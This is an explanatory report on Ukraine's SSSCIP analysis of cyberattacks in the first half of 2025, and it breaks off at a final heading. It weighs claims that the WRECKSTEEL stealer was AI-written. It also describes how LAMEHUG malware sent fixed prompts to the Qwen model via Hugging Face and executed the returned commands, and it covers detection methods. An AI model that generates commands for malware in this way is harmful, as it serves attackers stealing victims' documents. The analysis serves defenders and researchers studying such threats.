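# Ukraine's SSSCIP report on Russian AI-assisted cyberattacks in the first half of 2025

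## What is the SSSCIP report, and what did it find?

*Russian Cyber Operations* (2025) is a 23-page report by the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine (SSSCIP), the government agency responsible for the security of state information systems. It describes cyberattacks on Ukraine from January to June 2025. Press coverage focused on the finding that hackers attacking Ukraine were now using artificial intelligence (AI) to write malicious software as well as deceptive emails. Most of the report deals with other matters, which give context for judging the AI finding.

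The report, subtitled "Analytics for the H1 2025" (the first half of the year), came out on Wednesday, 8 October 2025. The Record's *Russian hackers turn to AI as old tactics fail, Ukrainian CERT says* (2025) and The Hacker News' *From Phishing to Malware* (2025) both give the release day as Wednesday, and *UAC-0227*, an entry in the online malware encyclopedia Malpedia, dates the agency's own publication to the 8th. A summary by a trade body, the IT Ukraine Association's *Phishing, Zero-Click Exploits, AI Attacks* (2025), is dated 7 October and already offers a download, so the file may have gone online a day early.

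### The agency, its response team and its labels

Ukraine created the SSSCIP on 1 January 2007, according to the official history of the State Cyber Protection Center, the part of the agency that runs its technical defence. Over the next two years the agency built up CERT-UA, the Computer Emergency Response Team of Ukraine. CERT-UA investigates attacks, helps victims recover and publishes warnings. It serves state and local authorities, the armed forces and state enterprises, according to *CERT-UA*, its entry in Trusted Introducer's directory of such teams.

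The SSSCIP has published half-yearly reports since at least the second half of 2022. They draw on incidents that CERT-UA and the State Cyber Protection Center's monitoring unit handled themselves. The previous edition, *Russian Cyber Operations* for the second half of 2024, notes that the data leave out cases registered by other Ukrainian cyber centres and that private companies are not always willing to share information about attacks. The figures therefore cover Ukraine's public sector much better than its businesses.

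When several attacks seem to share an operator because their tools, servers or habits match, CERT-UA analysts group them into one threat cluster and give it a number that begins with "UAC". *In Ukraine, about 15 cyberattacks are recorded daily* (Rozgon, 2025) reported that the team was tracking more than 150 clusters by mid-2025.

A cluster's number does not identify who is behind it, but the Ukrainian government has attributed some clusters. In Ukrinform's *"Private" hacker groups start working for Russia*, the SSSCIP's head, Oleksandr Potii, attributed UAC-0010 to the FSB, Russia's security service, and UAC-0001 (better known as APT28) and UAC-0002 (better known as Sandworm) to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. He described UAC-0050 as a private group that now works for Russia. Not every cluster is Russian, as the SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* for the first half of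 2024 lists UAC-0027 as Chinese espionage. The H1 2025 report does not link UAC-0219, the cluster behind the AI finding, to any agency.

Malware is software designed to damage, control or spy on other people's computers. Phishing is sending messages that look trustworthy to trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or typing a password into a fake page. A stealer is malware designed to find files or passwords and send them to the attacker.

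### What the incident count measures

The SSSCIP counted 3,018 incidents in the first half of 2025, against 2,575 in the second half of 2024, and graded them by severity.

| Severity | H2 2024 | H1 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 6 | −4 (−40%) |
| Medium | 2,454 | 2,944 | +490 (+20%) |
| Low | 110 | 67 | −43 (−39%) |
| Total | 2,575 | 3,018 | +443 (+17%) |

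Medium-severity incidents account for all of the growth. They rose by 490, while high- and low-severity incidents fell by a combined 47, so the total rose by 443. The 40% drop in high-severity incidents is a drop of only four. Critical and high-severity incidents together had already fallen from 187 in the second half of 2023 to 48 in the first half of 2024 and 11 in the second. They fell again to 7 in the first half of 2025, but numbers this small could easily have moved the other way.

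The Record wrongly described the rise in incidents as about 20% over the same period of the previous year, when the agency was comparing with the preceding six months. The increase over the first half of 2024, for which the SSSCIP had counted 1,739 incidents, is about 74%.

This count includes attempted attacks as well as break-ins. A wave of malicious emails counts even if nobody opens them, and malware mailings and phishing attempts made up most of the total. Not every incident is the work of the Russian state, despite the report's title. The State Cyber Protection Centre's separate publication, *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System* (2025), covers the agency's own monitoring system over the same six months. The Centre's analysts handled 535 incidents and could link only 221 of them to a known cluster. One of the three most active clusters, UAC-0202, spread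 through pirated software, and its motives included mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

The 17% rise is a reliable measure of the agency's workload but only a rough measure of Russian activity, because detection also improved. The SSSCIP acknowledges that its ability to detect infections "is constantly improving" and that this affects the statistics, alongside a real increase in attacks. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed. In the same half-year, the State Cyber Protection Centre added network sensors at 11 more organisations and protection software at 11 (possibly the same ones), which brought the number of monitored workstations and servers above 40,000. More sensors detect more malware even when attackers do nothing new. CERT-UA attached the same caution to its totals for the whole of 2025, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased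 by 37%* (2026).

Local authorities were the most frequent target, with 34% of incidents, up from 32% in the previous half-year. The military share rose from 19% to 23%, the government share fell from 26% to 19%, and the energy share fell from 5% to 4%. Because the total grew, to 3,018, a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. Energy's 4% is about 120 incidents, close to the 127 the SSSCIP counted in the second half of 2024. Incidents at government bodies fell from 665 to about 570.

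The word "military" is also a loose translation. The Ukrainian edition, the SSSCIP's *Російські кібероперації* (2025), has "security and defence sector", a wider category. That may explain why Potii said, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Over 80% of Russian cyberattacks in H1 2025* (2025), that 82% of incidents hit civilian infrastructure, which leaves 18%, less than the report's 23%. The two figures are consistent if Potii counted some security bodies, such as the police, as civilian.

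### Theft without a foothold

Spying malware traditionally starts again whenever the computer does, which specialists call persistence, and takes orders from a server that the attackers control. The SSSCIP writes that by 2025 such servers were blocked within a few hours of being discovered. Malware is of little use to attackers once its server is blocked, so some hackers moved to a tactic that the agency calls "Steal & Go", using scripts that copy what they can and are not built to survive a restart.

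The report describes two clusters that worked this way. UAC-0218 sent emails with a link to an archive on E-Disk, a Ukrainian file-storage service. The archive held a script, HOMESTEEL, that searched the user's folders for certain types of file and uploaded them. UAC-0219 used WRECKSTEEL, the program the agency thinks was partly written with AI, to steal files and take screenshots. Blocking a server within hours works well against an intruder who plans to stay for months, but it may come too late against a script that has already uploaded the files.

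Other new campaigns also used stealers. From February 2025, UAC-0226 emailed Excel spreadsheets with hidden code to defence innovators, military units, police and local councils. One of its programs, GIFTEDCROOK, took saved logins and browsing history from web browsers and sent them to a Telegram chat. From at least March, UAC-0227 spied on local authorities, critical infrastructure and army recruitment offices. It tried several kinds of lure before settling on image files that opened in the victim's browser and started a chain of downloads.

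### Attacks that need no click

All of these campaigns depended on someone making a mistake. A zero-click attack instead exploits a software flaw, so the attacker doesn't have to trick the victim into doing anything. The term is slightly inexact here because the victim still had to open an email, but opening it was enough for the attack to work.

The flaws were in Roundcube and Zimbra, two webmail programs widely used in Ukraine. When someone opened a rigged message in the browser, the attackers' code ran inside that person's mailbox. It could collect login details, copy the contact list and set up a filter that forwarded all mail to the attackers. Another version of the attack placed an invisible login form in the message, and the browser filled in the saved password. One of the Roundcube flaws also let attackers run code on the mail server.

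The Roundcube flaw that attackers exploited most dated from 2023, and many organisations had not installed the fix. The SSSCIP attributes most of the webmail campaigns to APT28 "with varying levels of confidence". In its previous report, the SSSCIP had medium confidence in attributing a September 2024 attack through the same flaw to APT28.

### Sandworm and the railway

APT28 mostly spies on people's email. Sandworm, also part of the GRU, is known for destructive attacks. *Ukraine war*, by Estonia's state cybersecurity authority (RIA), blames Sandworm for the attacks that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and for NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and caused an estimated $10–11 billion in damage.

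Its largest operation of the half-year was against Ukrainian Railways (Ukrzaliznytsia), and reports of it dominated the news on 23 March 2025. The trains kept running, but ticket sales and some other services had to go offline for a time. Schwartz (2025), in *Ukrainian defenders report rise in Russian cyberattacks*, describes long lines at stations in a country where the war has grounded civil aviation and people depend on rail. According to the SSSCIP, the attackers used malware and delivery methods they had developed specifically for the company's systems. That implies a good deal of preparation. The agency does not say whether this was the one critical incident in its table.

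Energy companies remained Sandworm's main target, followed by the defence industry, internet providers and research institutions. The SSSCIP believes it stopped most of these attacks in time, but its evidence is indirect. In 2022 and 2023, pro-Russian hacktivist channels on Telegram published many of the group's results, whereas in the first half of 2025 they published only one, a breach of eight local internet providers. The agency calls successful defence the "likely reason" for the silence. That may well be right, but a group that had got into a network and wanted to keep its access for later would also stay quiet. An outside assessment, RIA's *War in Ukraine's cyberspace*, supports the agency's explanation by calling 2025 the first year since the full-scale invasion without a cyberattack of major societal impact in Ukraine.

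The report is more careful about the link between cyberattacks and missile strikes than some of the headlines about "hybrid warfare". Strikes sometimes followed or accompanied a Sandworm attack in the same region, but the SSSCIP writes that the correlation "is not always present". Some overlap would occur by chance in a country bombarded so often. However, the agency says the timing might be deliberate, because a cyberattack can add to the damage of a strike and defenders cannot respond as quickly during a large raid.

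### Hiding in ordinary services

Attackers also made more use of online services that their targets trust. They stored malware on Dropbox, Google Drive and OneDrive, built phishing pages with free web-hosting tools and sent stolen data to Telegram. Analysts are far less suspicious of a large upload to Dropbox than of the same upload to an unknown server. UAC-0010, the FSB cluster, posted the current addresses of its control servers on public text-sharing sites so it could change servers without losing contact with infected machines.

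The SSSCIP says that the tactic is old but the number of services involved has grown. Most companies remove malicious material within a few hours of a complaint, but as with "Steal & Go", attackers often need only a few hours.

### The agency's explanation

The SSSCIP attributes nearly all of these changes to better Ukrainian defences, which forced the attackers to adapt. It says that faster blocking of servers led to "Steal & Go", and that more suspicious users made ordinary phishing less productive, which pushed hackers towards zero-click flaws. The first claim is convincing, because attackers who keep losing servers would be expected to use a script that doesn't need a long-lived one. The second is harder to establish. As evidence that users are more careful, the agency notes that compromised accounts stayed at about 5% of incidents while phishing grew. But malware infections rose from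 13% to 21% of incidents over the same period, and the agency admits that the new methods are working.

The SSSCIP replies that a detected infection is a neutralised threat. That is true of malware that settles in and waits, but a stealer may have sent off the files before anyone noticed it. The reply also leaves out infections that nobody found. The SSSCIP is assessing its own work here and has an obvious interest in a favourable answer.

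The report mentions AI in only two passages. In a few lines on page 5, the agency describes it as part of a wider move towards automation, and a single sentence on page 13 mentions it in connection with WRECKSTEEL. None of the statistics separate AI-assisted attacks from the rest, so they don't show whether AI contributed to the 17% rise in incidents.

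## What does the report say about AI, and how strong is its evidence?

The SSSCIP makes two statements about AI-generated malware, one much more confident than the other. In the summary on page 5, it writes that the use of AI in cyberattacks "has reached a new level" and that some malware samples "show clear signs of being generated with AI". On page 13, it writes only that "there is reason to believe" AI generated the PowerShell scripts of WRECKSTEEL, the only program it links to AI by name. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows that both administrators and attackers use to automate tasks. Both statements concern code that someone produced with an AI tool beforehand, and the finished script contains no AI.

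The gap between the claim and the evidence is wider in the Ukrainian edition, where the SSSCIP states outright that hackers write malware with AI. In the English summary, the agency begins to make that claim but then comments on malware samples instead.

| | English edition | Ukrainian edition, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, page 5 | Some samples "show clear signs" of AI generation | Hackers now use AI to create malicious programs; "a number of viruses" have "clear signs" of it |
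| WRECKSTEEL, page 13 | "There is reason to believe" AI generated the PowerShell scripts | "There are grounds to believe" AI generated the PowerShell scripts |

The summary's mention of clear signs implies evidence that an analyst can point to, while "reason to believe" on page 13 suggests evidence that leans one way without settling the matter. The summary may rest on other samples that the agency chose not to describe, or it may state a cautious finding too firmly. The "number of viruses" could also be several versions of the same stealer. The sentence on page 13 is the safer guide to what the agency can support, because it concerns a program that other people can identify and examine.

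Press coverage was not always as cautious as the report. The Record wrote that researchers "believe" AI tools helped to create the scripts, but dev.ua described the WRECKSTEEL campaign as one of the most notable AI-based attacks on record.

### How WRECKSTEEL works

CERT-UA first described the stealer in an April 2025 alert. Malpedia's *UAC-0219* dates the alert to 1 April, while Antoniuk's *Hackers hit Ukrainian state agencies, critical infrastructure with new ‘Wrecksteel’ malware* dates it to Thursday, 3 April. Zahorulko's *UAC-0219 Attack Detection* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the alert.

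The attackers sent their messages from email accounts they had already broken into, so the messages came from real senders. Each message contained a link to a public file-sharing service such as DropMeFiles or Google Drive, sometimes inside an attached PDF. Antoniuk describes one email that claimed a government agency was about to cut salaries and offered a list of the employees affected.

Clicking the link delivered a loader, a small script that fetched and ran the PowerShell stealer. The attackers wrote the loader in VBScript, an older Microsoft scripting language, though its file name usually had a JavaScript extension. The stealer searched the computer for files with certain extensions (.doc, .xls, .pdf, .txt and others), took screenshots, and uploaded everything to the attackers' server with cURL, a standard tool for transferring data. It did not run again after a restart, which fits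 the "Steal & Go" tactic.

In the 2024 version, according to Zahorulko, the attackers sent a Windows program built with NSIS, a tool for making installers. It contained a decoy PDF or JPG, a VBScript stealer and a copy of IrfanView, an ordinary image viewer that can also capture the screen. In 2025 they moved the screenshot function into PowerShell, and Bitdefender's *WRECKSTEEL Campaign Uses Fake HR Emails to Spy on Ukrainian Government Systems* notes that this removed the need for a third-party program.

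The SSSCIP suspects AI use only in the PowerShell scripts, and the group had a working stealer in VBScript before it had those, which limits how much AI can have contributed. The suspicion is plausible because large language models (AI systems that produce text or code from written instructions) are good at rewriting a short program in another language, but a competent programmer can also do this without one.

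### Did the spring alert mention AI?

CERT-UA reported at least three attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure during March 2025, but its alert apparently did not mention AI. Zahorulko and Antoniuk relay its findings and don't mention AI. Neither does Paganini (2025), who quotes the alert directly in *CERT-UA reports attacks in March 2025 targeting Ukrainian agencies with WRECKSTEEL Malware*, nor UNN's *The State Service of Special Communications reported new cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. All four would probably not have left out such a newsworthy detail.

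CERT-UA's analysts therefore probably began to suspect AI between April and October, after either re-examining the March scripts or looking at newer ones. Or they may have suspected it in the spring without saying so. The SSSCIP does not explain the change, which matters a little because a second look at old scripts would be a different kind of evidence from new scripts with clearer signs of AI.

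### What the agency leaves out

The SSSCIP does not describe any of the "clear signs" of AI use. It does not give the number of samples, name a model, or say whether AI wrote whole scripts or only parts of them. The agency's head, Oleksandr Potii, repeated the finding in RIA's *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview last updated in February 2026, but added no evidence.

The agency also does not say who is responsible for UAC-0219. CERT-UA named no country in its spring alert, though Antoniuk observes that most phishing-based espionage against Ukrainian government bodies comes from Russia. Malpedia calls the group's conduct consistent with a state-sponsored operation but does not name the state. The targets also fit such an operation. The alert lists state bodies and critical infrastructure, and the half-year report lists the Defence Forces. A Russian sponsor is the obvious guess, but the agency has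 not published its evidence that the hackers are Russian or that they used AI to write WRECKSTEEL, so headlines that present the malware as proof of both go too far.

### How analysts recognise AI-written code

Most of the signs of AI use are stylistic. The security company Arctic Wolf examined 22,331 files, gathered between February 2025 and February 2026, that matched its detection rules for AI-related malware. The typical traces were long tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists, chatbot-style section headings and emoji. Some files also contained citation markers that the DeepSeek chatbot inserts when it searches the web, which the attackers had pasted in with the code. Comments are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs, and malware authors seldom have a reason to explain their code to the people who find it.

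A case from the following summer shows what such evidence looks like when a company publishes it. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack* dates the write-up to 8 July. The attacker logged in to a company's Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a PowerShell script. The script mapped the Active Directory, the database in which a Windows network keeps its users and computers. Huntress reconstructed the whole script from Windows logs and pointed to these features:

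- The title called the script "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until the code ran.
- An example server name was still in place where the attacker should have entered a real one.
- The script tried five different ways of finding the network's main server, where a human author would normally choose one or two.
- It printed its progress in several colours.
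- It produced a formatted web page summing up the stolen data, for which a thief has little use.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably" AI-generated. That is probably right, though none of the five features proves it alone. People also leave placeholders in code they copy from tutorials, and they have advertised scripts on forums as "100% working" for years. The claim depends on all five features appearing together in one short file. Huntress shared the full script, so sceptics can check the evidence themselves.

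Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware*, a review of the company's own casework from July 2025 to June 2026, shows that initial AI tags are often wrong. Of 86 cases with an AI tag, only 34 were tagged correctly. Of the rest, 25 were harmless AI coding tools that had set off alarms, and 27 merely contained an AI-related keyword.

Two cases in the review differ in how strong their evidence of AI use is. In a ransomware attack, Sophos found PowerShell commands with step-by-step comments and a uniform structure, much like the traces that Arctic Wolf lists. Sophos judged this evidence circumstantial and warned readers not to treat it as proof. In the other case, investigators recovered the source code of a remote-control program and the log of every change to it. An account named "claude", belonging to Anthropic's AI model, appeared in that log beside the human developer's, so investigators did not have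 to infer AI use from the code's style.

Later in the same article, however, Sophos writes of the ransomware attack that "AI appears to have written the tooling", so a case it had called "possible" became a likely one within a few paragraphs. A similar shift may have occurred between page 13 and page 5 of the SSSCIP's report.

Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably tell whether a model wrote a piece of code. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on two million code samples, some written by people and some by 77 different models, and judged the results "far below practical usability". The detectors did worst on programming languages and kinds of software absent from their training data, on code written jointly by a person and a model, and on code from models steered to imitate human style. Malware could easily fall into all of these groups, and the nine languages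 in the benchmark do not include PowerShell or VBScript.

CERT-UA's analysts had more information than an automatic detector has, because they could compare the PowerShell scripts with the same group's earlier VBScript. A sudden change in commenting habits between the two would be better evidence of AI use than the style of either one. The SSSCIP doesn't say whether the analysts made that comparison.

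### Could the agency have reasons for its silence?

A response team at war has reasons to keep its methods secret. Arctic Wolf built its detection rules from these stylistic traces, and an attacker who knows which ones defenders look for can quickly delete them. The SSSCIP marked its report TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it, so it had to assume that the attackers would read it and adapt. Potii also told RIA that Ukraine exchanges threat data with its partners, who may well have seen the evidence that the public has not.

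This explains some of the omissions better than others. Attackers would learn nothing useful from how many samples the agency examined or how confident its analysts were. According to Paganini, CERT-UA's spring alert also included indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them, even though these quickly lose their value once attackers know about them. Huntress and Arctic Wolf sell detection services and still published the signs they rely on.

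The reply shows that the agency's silence is poor evidence against the finding, but it doesn't replace the missing evidence. Readers outside the agency's circle of partners can rely only on CERT-UA's reputation and the general likelihood of the claim, which is fairly high. Arctic Wolf describes AI assistance as a routine part of malware writing by early 2026, with a sharp rise soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, shortly before the March attacks. Its count of 22,331 files may include false alarms, because the company found them by searching for the same traces that can mislead. But even if a large share were false alarms, AI-written scripts would not have been unusual in 2025.

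### What AI would change for a simple stealer

UNN's *CERT-UA records new cyberattack tactics and AI use against Ukraine*, a news item on the report, says AI makes the attacks faster and more flexible. The report does not say this or give any measurements to support it, but other research supports the general idea.

Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, trained small, freely available language models to write malicious PowerShell from plain-language descriptions of real malware. They ran the generated scripts and the originals in an isolated test system and compared the suspicious events each caused. For each pair, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the share of all events caused by either script that both scripts caused. The median was 84.5%, and in 48.4% of cases the events matched completely, although the generated code often differed from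 the original.

That would let the operators of a stealer like WRECKSTEEL produce new versions with little effort. Antivirus programs that look for a known file or string of text would miss a rewritten script until someone added it to their lists. Arctic Wolf found that 39% of its files had escaped every signature-based scanner at the time of collection, though new human-written malware often does too. Operators would also need less skill, but they would still need some. Pianese and colleagues used descriptions that set out the malware's operations step by step and often named the parts of Windows involved, so whoever gives such instructions already has a fair idea of how the theft should work.

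The rest of the attack is unchanged. UAC-0219 still needs a hijacked email account and a victim who clicks. The script still has to read many documents and send them out of the network, which a monitoring program can detect whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Huntress says of its own case that AI "isn't changing the game". A new script also doesn't help much once defenders have blocked the server it connects to.

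AI may hinder attribution more than detection, because CERT-UA uses programming style, among other habits, to assign attacks to clusters. Arctic Wolf warns that code from the same model has the same quirks whether a state agency or a petty criminal asked for it. If AI did write the WRECKSTEEL scripts, investigators can learn little from their style about who runs UAC-0219, and would have to rely on the cluster's servers, lures and choice of victims.

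## How did LAMEHUG use a language model, and how is it connected to the report?

LAMEHUG is a stealer that, while running on a victim's computer, got its commands from a language model. According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), the team learned of it on 10 July 2025, ten days after the period covered by the half-year report. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks, dates CERT-UA's public alert to 17 July. The half-year report, published in October, does not mention LAMEHUG, the Qwen model that the malware used, or Hugging Face, the service through which it accessed the model.

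People often discuss LAMEHUG and the half-year report together because the same agency disclosed the malware and published the report within three months, and both concern AI. Potii also cited LAMEHUG in his interview with RIA as an example of hackers adopting advanced technology. The report's coverage of APT28, the group that CERT-UA links to LAMEHUG, concerns the group's attacks on webmail.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls LAMEHUG PROMPTSTEAL, reports that Google first saw the malware in June, within the half-year the SSSCIP report covers. But the SSSCIP counts incidents that its own teams handled, and CERT-UA heard of this one in July, so it would belong in the next set of figures. The agency's staff knew about LAMEHUG by October, and it may have influenced their remark that AI use "has reached a new level", but the evidence they gave was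 malware written with AI.

### From email to stolen documents

The attackers took over an email account and used it to email government bodies, posing as a ministry representative. They attached a ZIP archive that looked like a PDF appendix. The archive contained a .pif file, an old file type that Windows runs as a program. They had written the program in Python and packaged it with PyInstaller, a common tool that lets Python programs run on computers without Python installed.

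Anyone who opened the file saw a real PDF. In *What Is LameHug?*, an analysis for the security company ThreatLocker, Li and Moutos could not say why the program created it. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* argues convincingly that it was a decoy, with content aimed at a government agency, to make the attachment look genuine.

Behind the decoy, the program contacted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and can run them remotely. It sent two prompts to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely available model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming tasks. The first prompt was for Windows commands to collect details of the computer's hardware, running programs and network. The second was for commands to find Office, PDF and text files in the user's main folders and copy them to one place. The program ran the commands the model returned without checking them, then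 sent the collected details and files to a server that the attackers had set up on a legitimate system they had broken into.

The model played a small part in this. The attackers had written both instructions in advance, and the published analyses do not describe the program sending the model any information about the infected computer. The model therefore had nothing to adapt to. Splunk nonetheless describes LAMEHUG as "adapting its behavior to evade detection", which its own account of the code does not support. A Cybaverse blog post wrongly describes a model inside the malware that interprets the victim's system logs, when the model ran on remote servers.

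CERT-UA found at least two other versions, one named as an "uncensored" AI image generator. These used a second model to produce pictures while stealing data in the background. Splunk says the attackers emailed them as attachments, but CERT-UA's alert mentions only the fake appendix in the emails and does not say how the image generators were delivered.

Li and Moutos compared the two designs. The image generator stored its instructions in readable text and contained the password for the attackers' server. The design they call newer, which matches the one in the ministry emails, stored its instructions in Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. It uploaded files to a web page without using a stored password.

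### How this differs from WRECKSTEEL

| | WRECKSTEEL | LAMEHUG |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Probably to write scripts before the attack | To produce commands during the attack |
| Model | Unknown | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
| Evidence | CERT-UA's judgement, with no details published | The model's name and the instructions are in the program |
| Needs an AI service to work | No | Yes |
| Operator | UAC-0219, which the SSSCIP links to no agency | APT28, with moderate confidence |

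The evidence of AI use is much stronger for LAMEHUG than for WRECKSTEEL. Analysts at several companies examined LAMEHUG's code and found the same model and instructions. But this doesn't confirm that AI wrote WRECKSTEEL, or show whether APT28 had AI help in writing LAMEHUG's own Python code.

### Who was behind it?

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with "moderate" confidence. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that also advises on cybersecurity, points out that CERT-UA gave no reasons. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a summary published on 28 July, kept the qualification.

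Later accounts tended to omit the confidence level. Potii told RIA that the GRU used LAMEHUG, and MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, names APT28. The entry adds little independent evidence, because MITRE compiled it from other organisations' reports.

Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that it identified APT28 using the malware in June, before CERT-UA had heard of it, so the two organisations probably relied on at least partly different observations. This makes the attribution to APT28 somewhat more likely than CERT-UA's "moderate" confidence alone would suggest, though Google does not publish its reasons either.

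The quality of the code fits the attribution to APT28 less well. Simonovich found the scripts basic and without the evasion techniques expected of APT28, and took this as a sign that the group was testing an idea, but the scripts could also be the work of a less skilled group.

### The access tokens

A program that uses Hugging Face's service normally identifies itself with an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Simonovich estimates that the attackers used about 270 tokens. A program making a couple of requests per victim would need far fewer, so most were probably spares in case Hugging Face cancelled some or limited their use.

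Google says the attackers "likely" stole the tokens, but they may not have needed to. According to Fishbein (2026) in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, a free Hugging Face account requires no payment method and allows a few hundred requests an hour, and attackers can easily create new tokens.

Fishbein also says that nobody had observed a token inside LAMEHUG, which conflicts with Simonovich's figure. Simonovich's figure is better supported because it comes from examining the malware, whereas Fishbein relies on the fact that Splunk didn't report any tokens.

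### Is this kind of malware hard to detect?

Antivirus signatures match known text or code, but LAMEHUG's file does not contain the commands it will run, and a model may word them differently each time. Simonovich concludes that signature detection fails and adds that requests to an AI service look like legitimate traffic. Candid.Technology reported that an advisory from IBM's X-Force security team also warned about the malware's ability to generate its own commands. The Record's *Ukraine says Russia is deploying AI-powered malware on the battlefield* reports that Ukrainian officials said in 2026 that such tools are harder for traditional security products to detect because they generate actions in real time.

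This argument is sound for signatures of the commands, but defenders can also look for the instructions and tokens, which stay the same from one run to the next. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, of the security company SentinelOne, describe using both to hunt for this type of malware. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, for the distinctive formats of AI companies' access keys. The search returned more than 7,000 files with over 6,000 different keys.

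Most of those files were harmless software whose developers had left a key inside, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key alone is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious. The researchers also searched for embedded instructions and had a language model judge whether they were malicious, which uncovered previously unknown malware. This method finds files that someone has already uploaded, so it helps later victims more than the first. Attackers can also disguise the instructions better than Base64 does, and Google reports that newer LAMEHUG samples use more obfuscation.

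The commands may also vary less than the argument implies. Splunk intercepted the model's replies and names four standard Windows tools that the commands used to gather information. All four also appear in the command sequence that CERT-UA recorded. Two sets of replies are a small sample, but the overlap is unsurprising because the instructions never change and Windows has a limited number of ways to list its own settings.

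Splunk built 14 detection rules for LAMEHUG. Of the eight it describes in detail, seven look for ordinary behaviour, such as querying the hardware or copying many documents, and would work equally well against malware that does not use AI. They can also raise false alarms, because administrators use the same tools. MITRE ATT&CK also classifies the malware under existing categories, including its exchange with Qwen, which it lists as two-way communication through a web service.

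Splunk's eighth rule looks for scripting tools that contact Hugging Face. Splunk's *Analytics Story* calls such traffic abnormal in most company networks, but Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, warns that attackers can hide among the growing number of legitimate requests to AI services. Which is right depends on the network, because a Python program contacting Hugging Face would stand out in a ministry department where nobody writes software but might not at a technology company.

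Relying on an outside service is a more basic weakness. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, argues that the attackers could have generated the commands on their own computers, tested them and put them in the program. This would have avoided both the risk of faulty commands and the requests to Hugging Face, which probably left records investigators could examine. Wiz reviewed LAMEHUG with three other cases and suspects the attackers used AI mainly for its novelty.

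Hugging Face could also have cancelled the tokens, which would have left copies already sent out with no commands to run. Fishbein and a colleague extracted 647 AI keys from files on VirusTotal and found that about 99.5% no longer worked, which suggests that AI companies search the site for their own keys and cancel them quickly. But many of the files were old, so some keys had probably lapsed for other reasons. The analyses of LAMEHUG do not report whether Hugging Face cancelled the tokens. The attackers could easily get new ones, but they would have to put them in a new copy of the malware and trick the victim again.

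Attackers can avoid this weakness by running the model on the victim's machine, as researchers did with PromptLock, an academic ransomware prototype. Most office computers could not run a model as large as LAMEHUG's, which has 32 billion parameters.

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) has little bearing on LAMEHUG. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products caught all 12 without any new detection method. Those 12 included ransomware that AI had probably helped to write and ordinary malware posing as an AI app, but Unit 42 does not describe any of them as querying a model while running. The data from customers' computers also end in June 2025, the month Google first saw LAMEHUG.

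### Did it work?

Google said LAMEHUG was the first malware it had observed "querying an LLM deployed in live operations". That claim is narrower than the common description of LAMEHUG as the first malware of its kind. The common description may be wrong, because Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro found a program called MalTerminal that is possibly older. Google also distinguished LAMEHUG from PROMPTFLUX, a program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code and seemed to be still in testing.

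Simonovich's view that LAMEHUG was a trial is compatible with live use, because APT28 could have been testing a new technique on real targets. A decoy prepared for a government agency suggests that the group hoped to get real documents. The newer samples, which also communicate differently with the attackers' server, show that someone thought the malware worth improving.

In *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, Joyce (2025), a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, writes that Google disabled "assets" associated with the group. Joyce does not specify them, and Google ran neither Qwen nor Hugging Face. Joyce also mentions improvements to Google's own model, but these would not have affected LAMEHUG.

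In July 2025, it was unclear whether LAMEHUG had stolen anything. CERT-UA's alert described what it could collect but did not name any victims or say how many people had opened the attachment. Google's November report confirmed that APT28 had used LAMEHUG against Ukraine, and MITRE's April 2026 entry repeated this, but neither identified a successful theft.

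## What happened to AI-assisted attacks on Ukraine after the report?

Ukrainian officials continued to report AI-assisted attacks in 2026, but the SSSCIP left the subject out of its next half-yearly report, *Cyber Threats* (2026). That report covers July to December 2025, when CERT-UA disclosed LAMEHUG. Its English text discusses APT28 but does not mention AI, LAMEHUG or WRECKSTEEL. UAC-0219, the cluster that used WRECKSTEEL, appears only as a row in two charts of activity over the year.

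In its previous report, the SSSCIP had predicted that attackers who used AI to write malware were "certainly not going to stop there". The later report's omission of the topic may reflect how the agency chooses what to cover, since CERT-UA had already described LAMEHUG in a public alert, or analysts may have seen few such cases. The omission is poor evidence that attackers stopped using AI, because in early 2026 the agency's head, Oleksandr Potii, was still naming AI as a factor in the attacks.

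### From quick theft to lasting access

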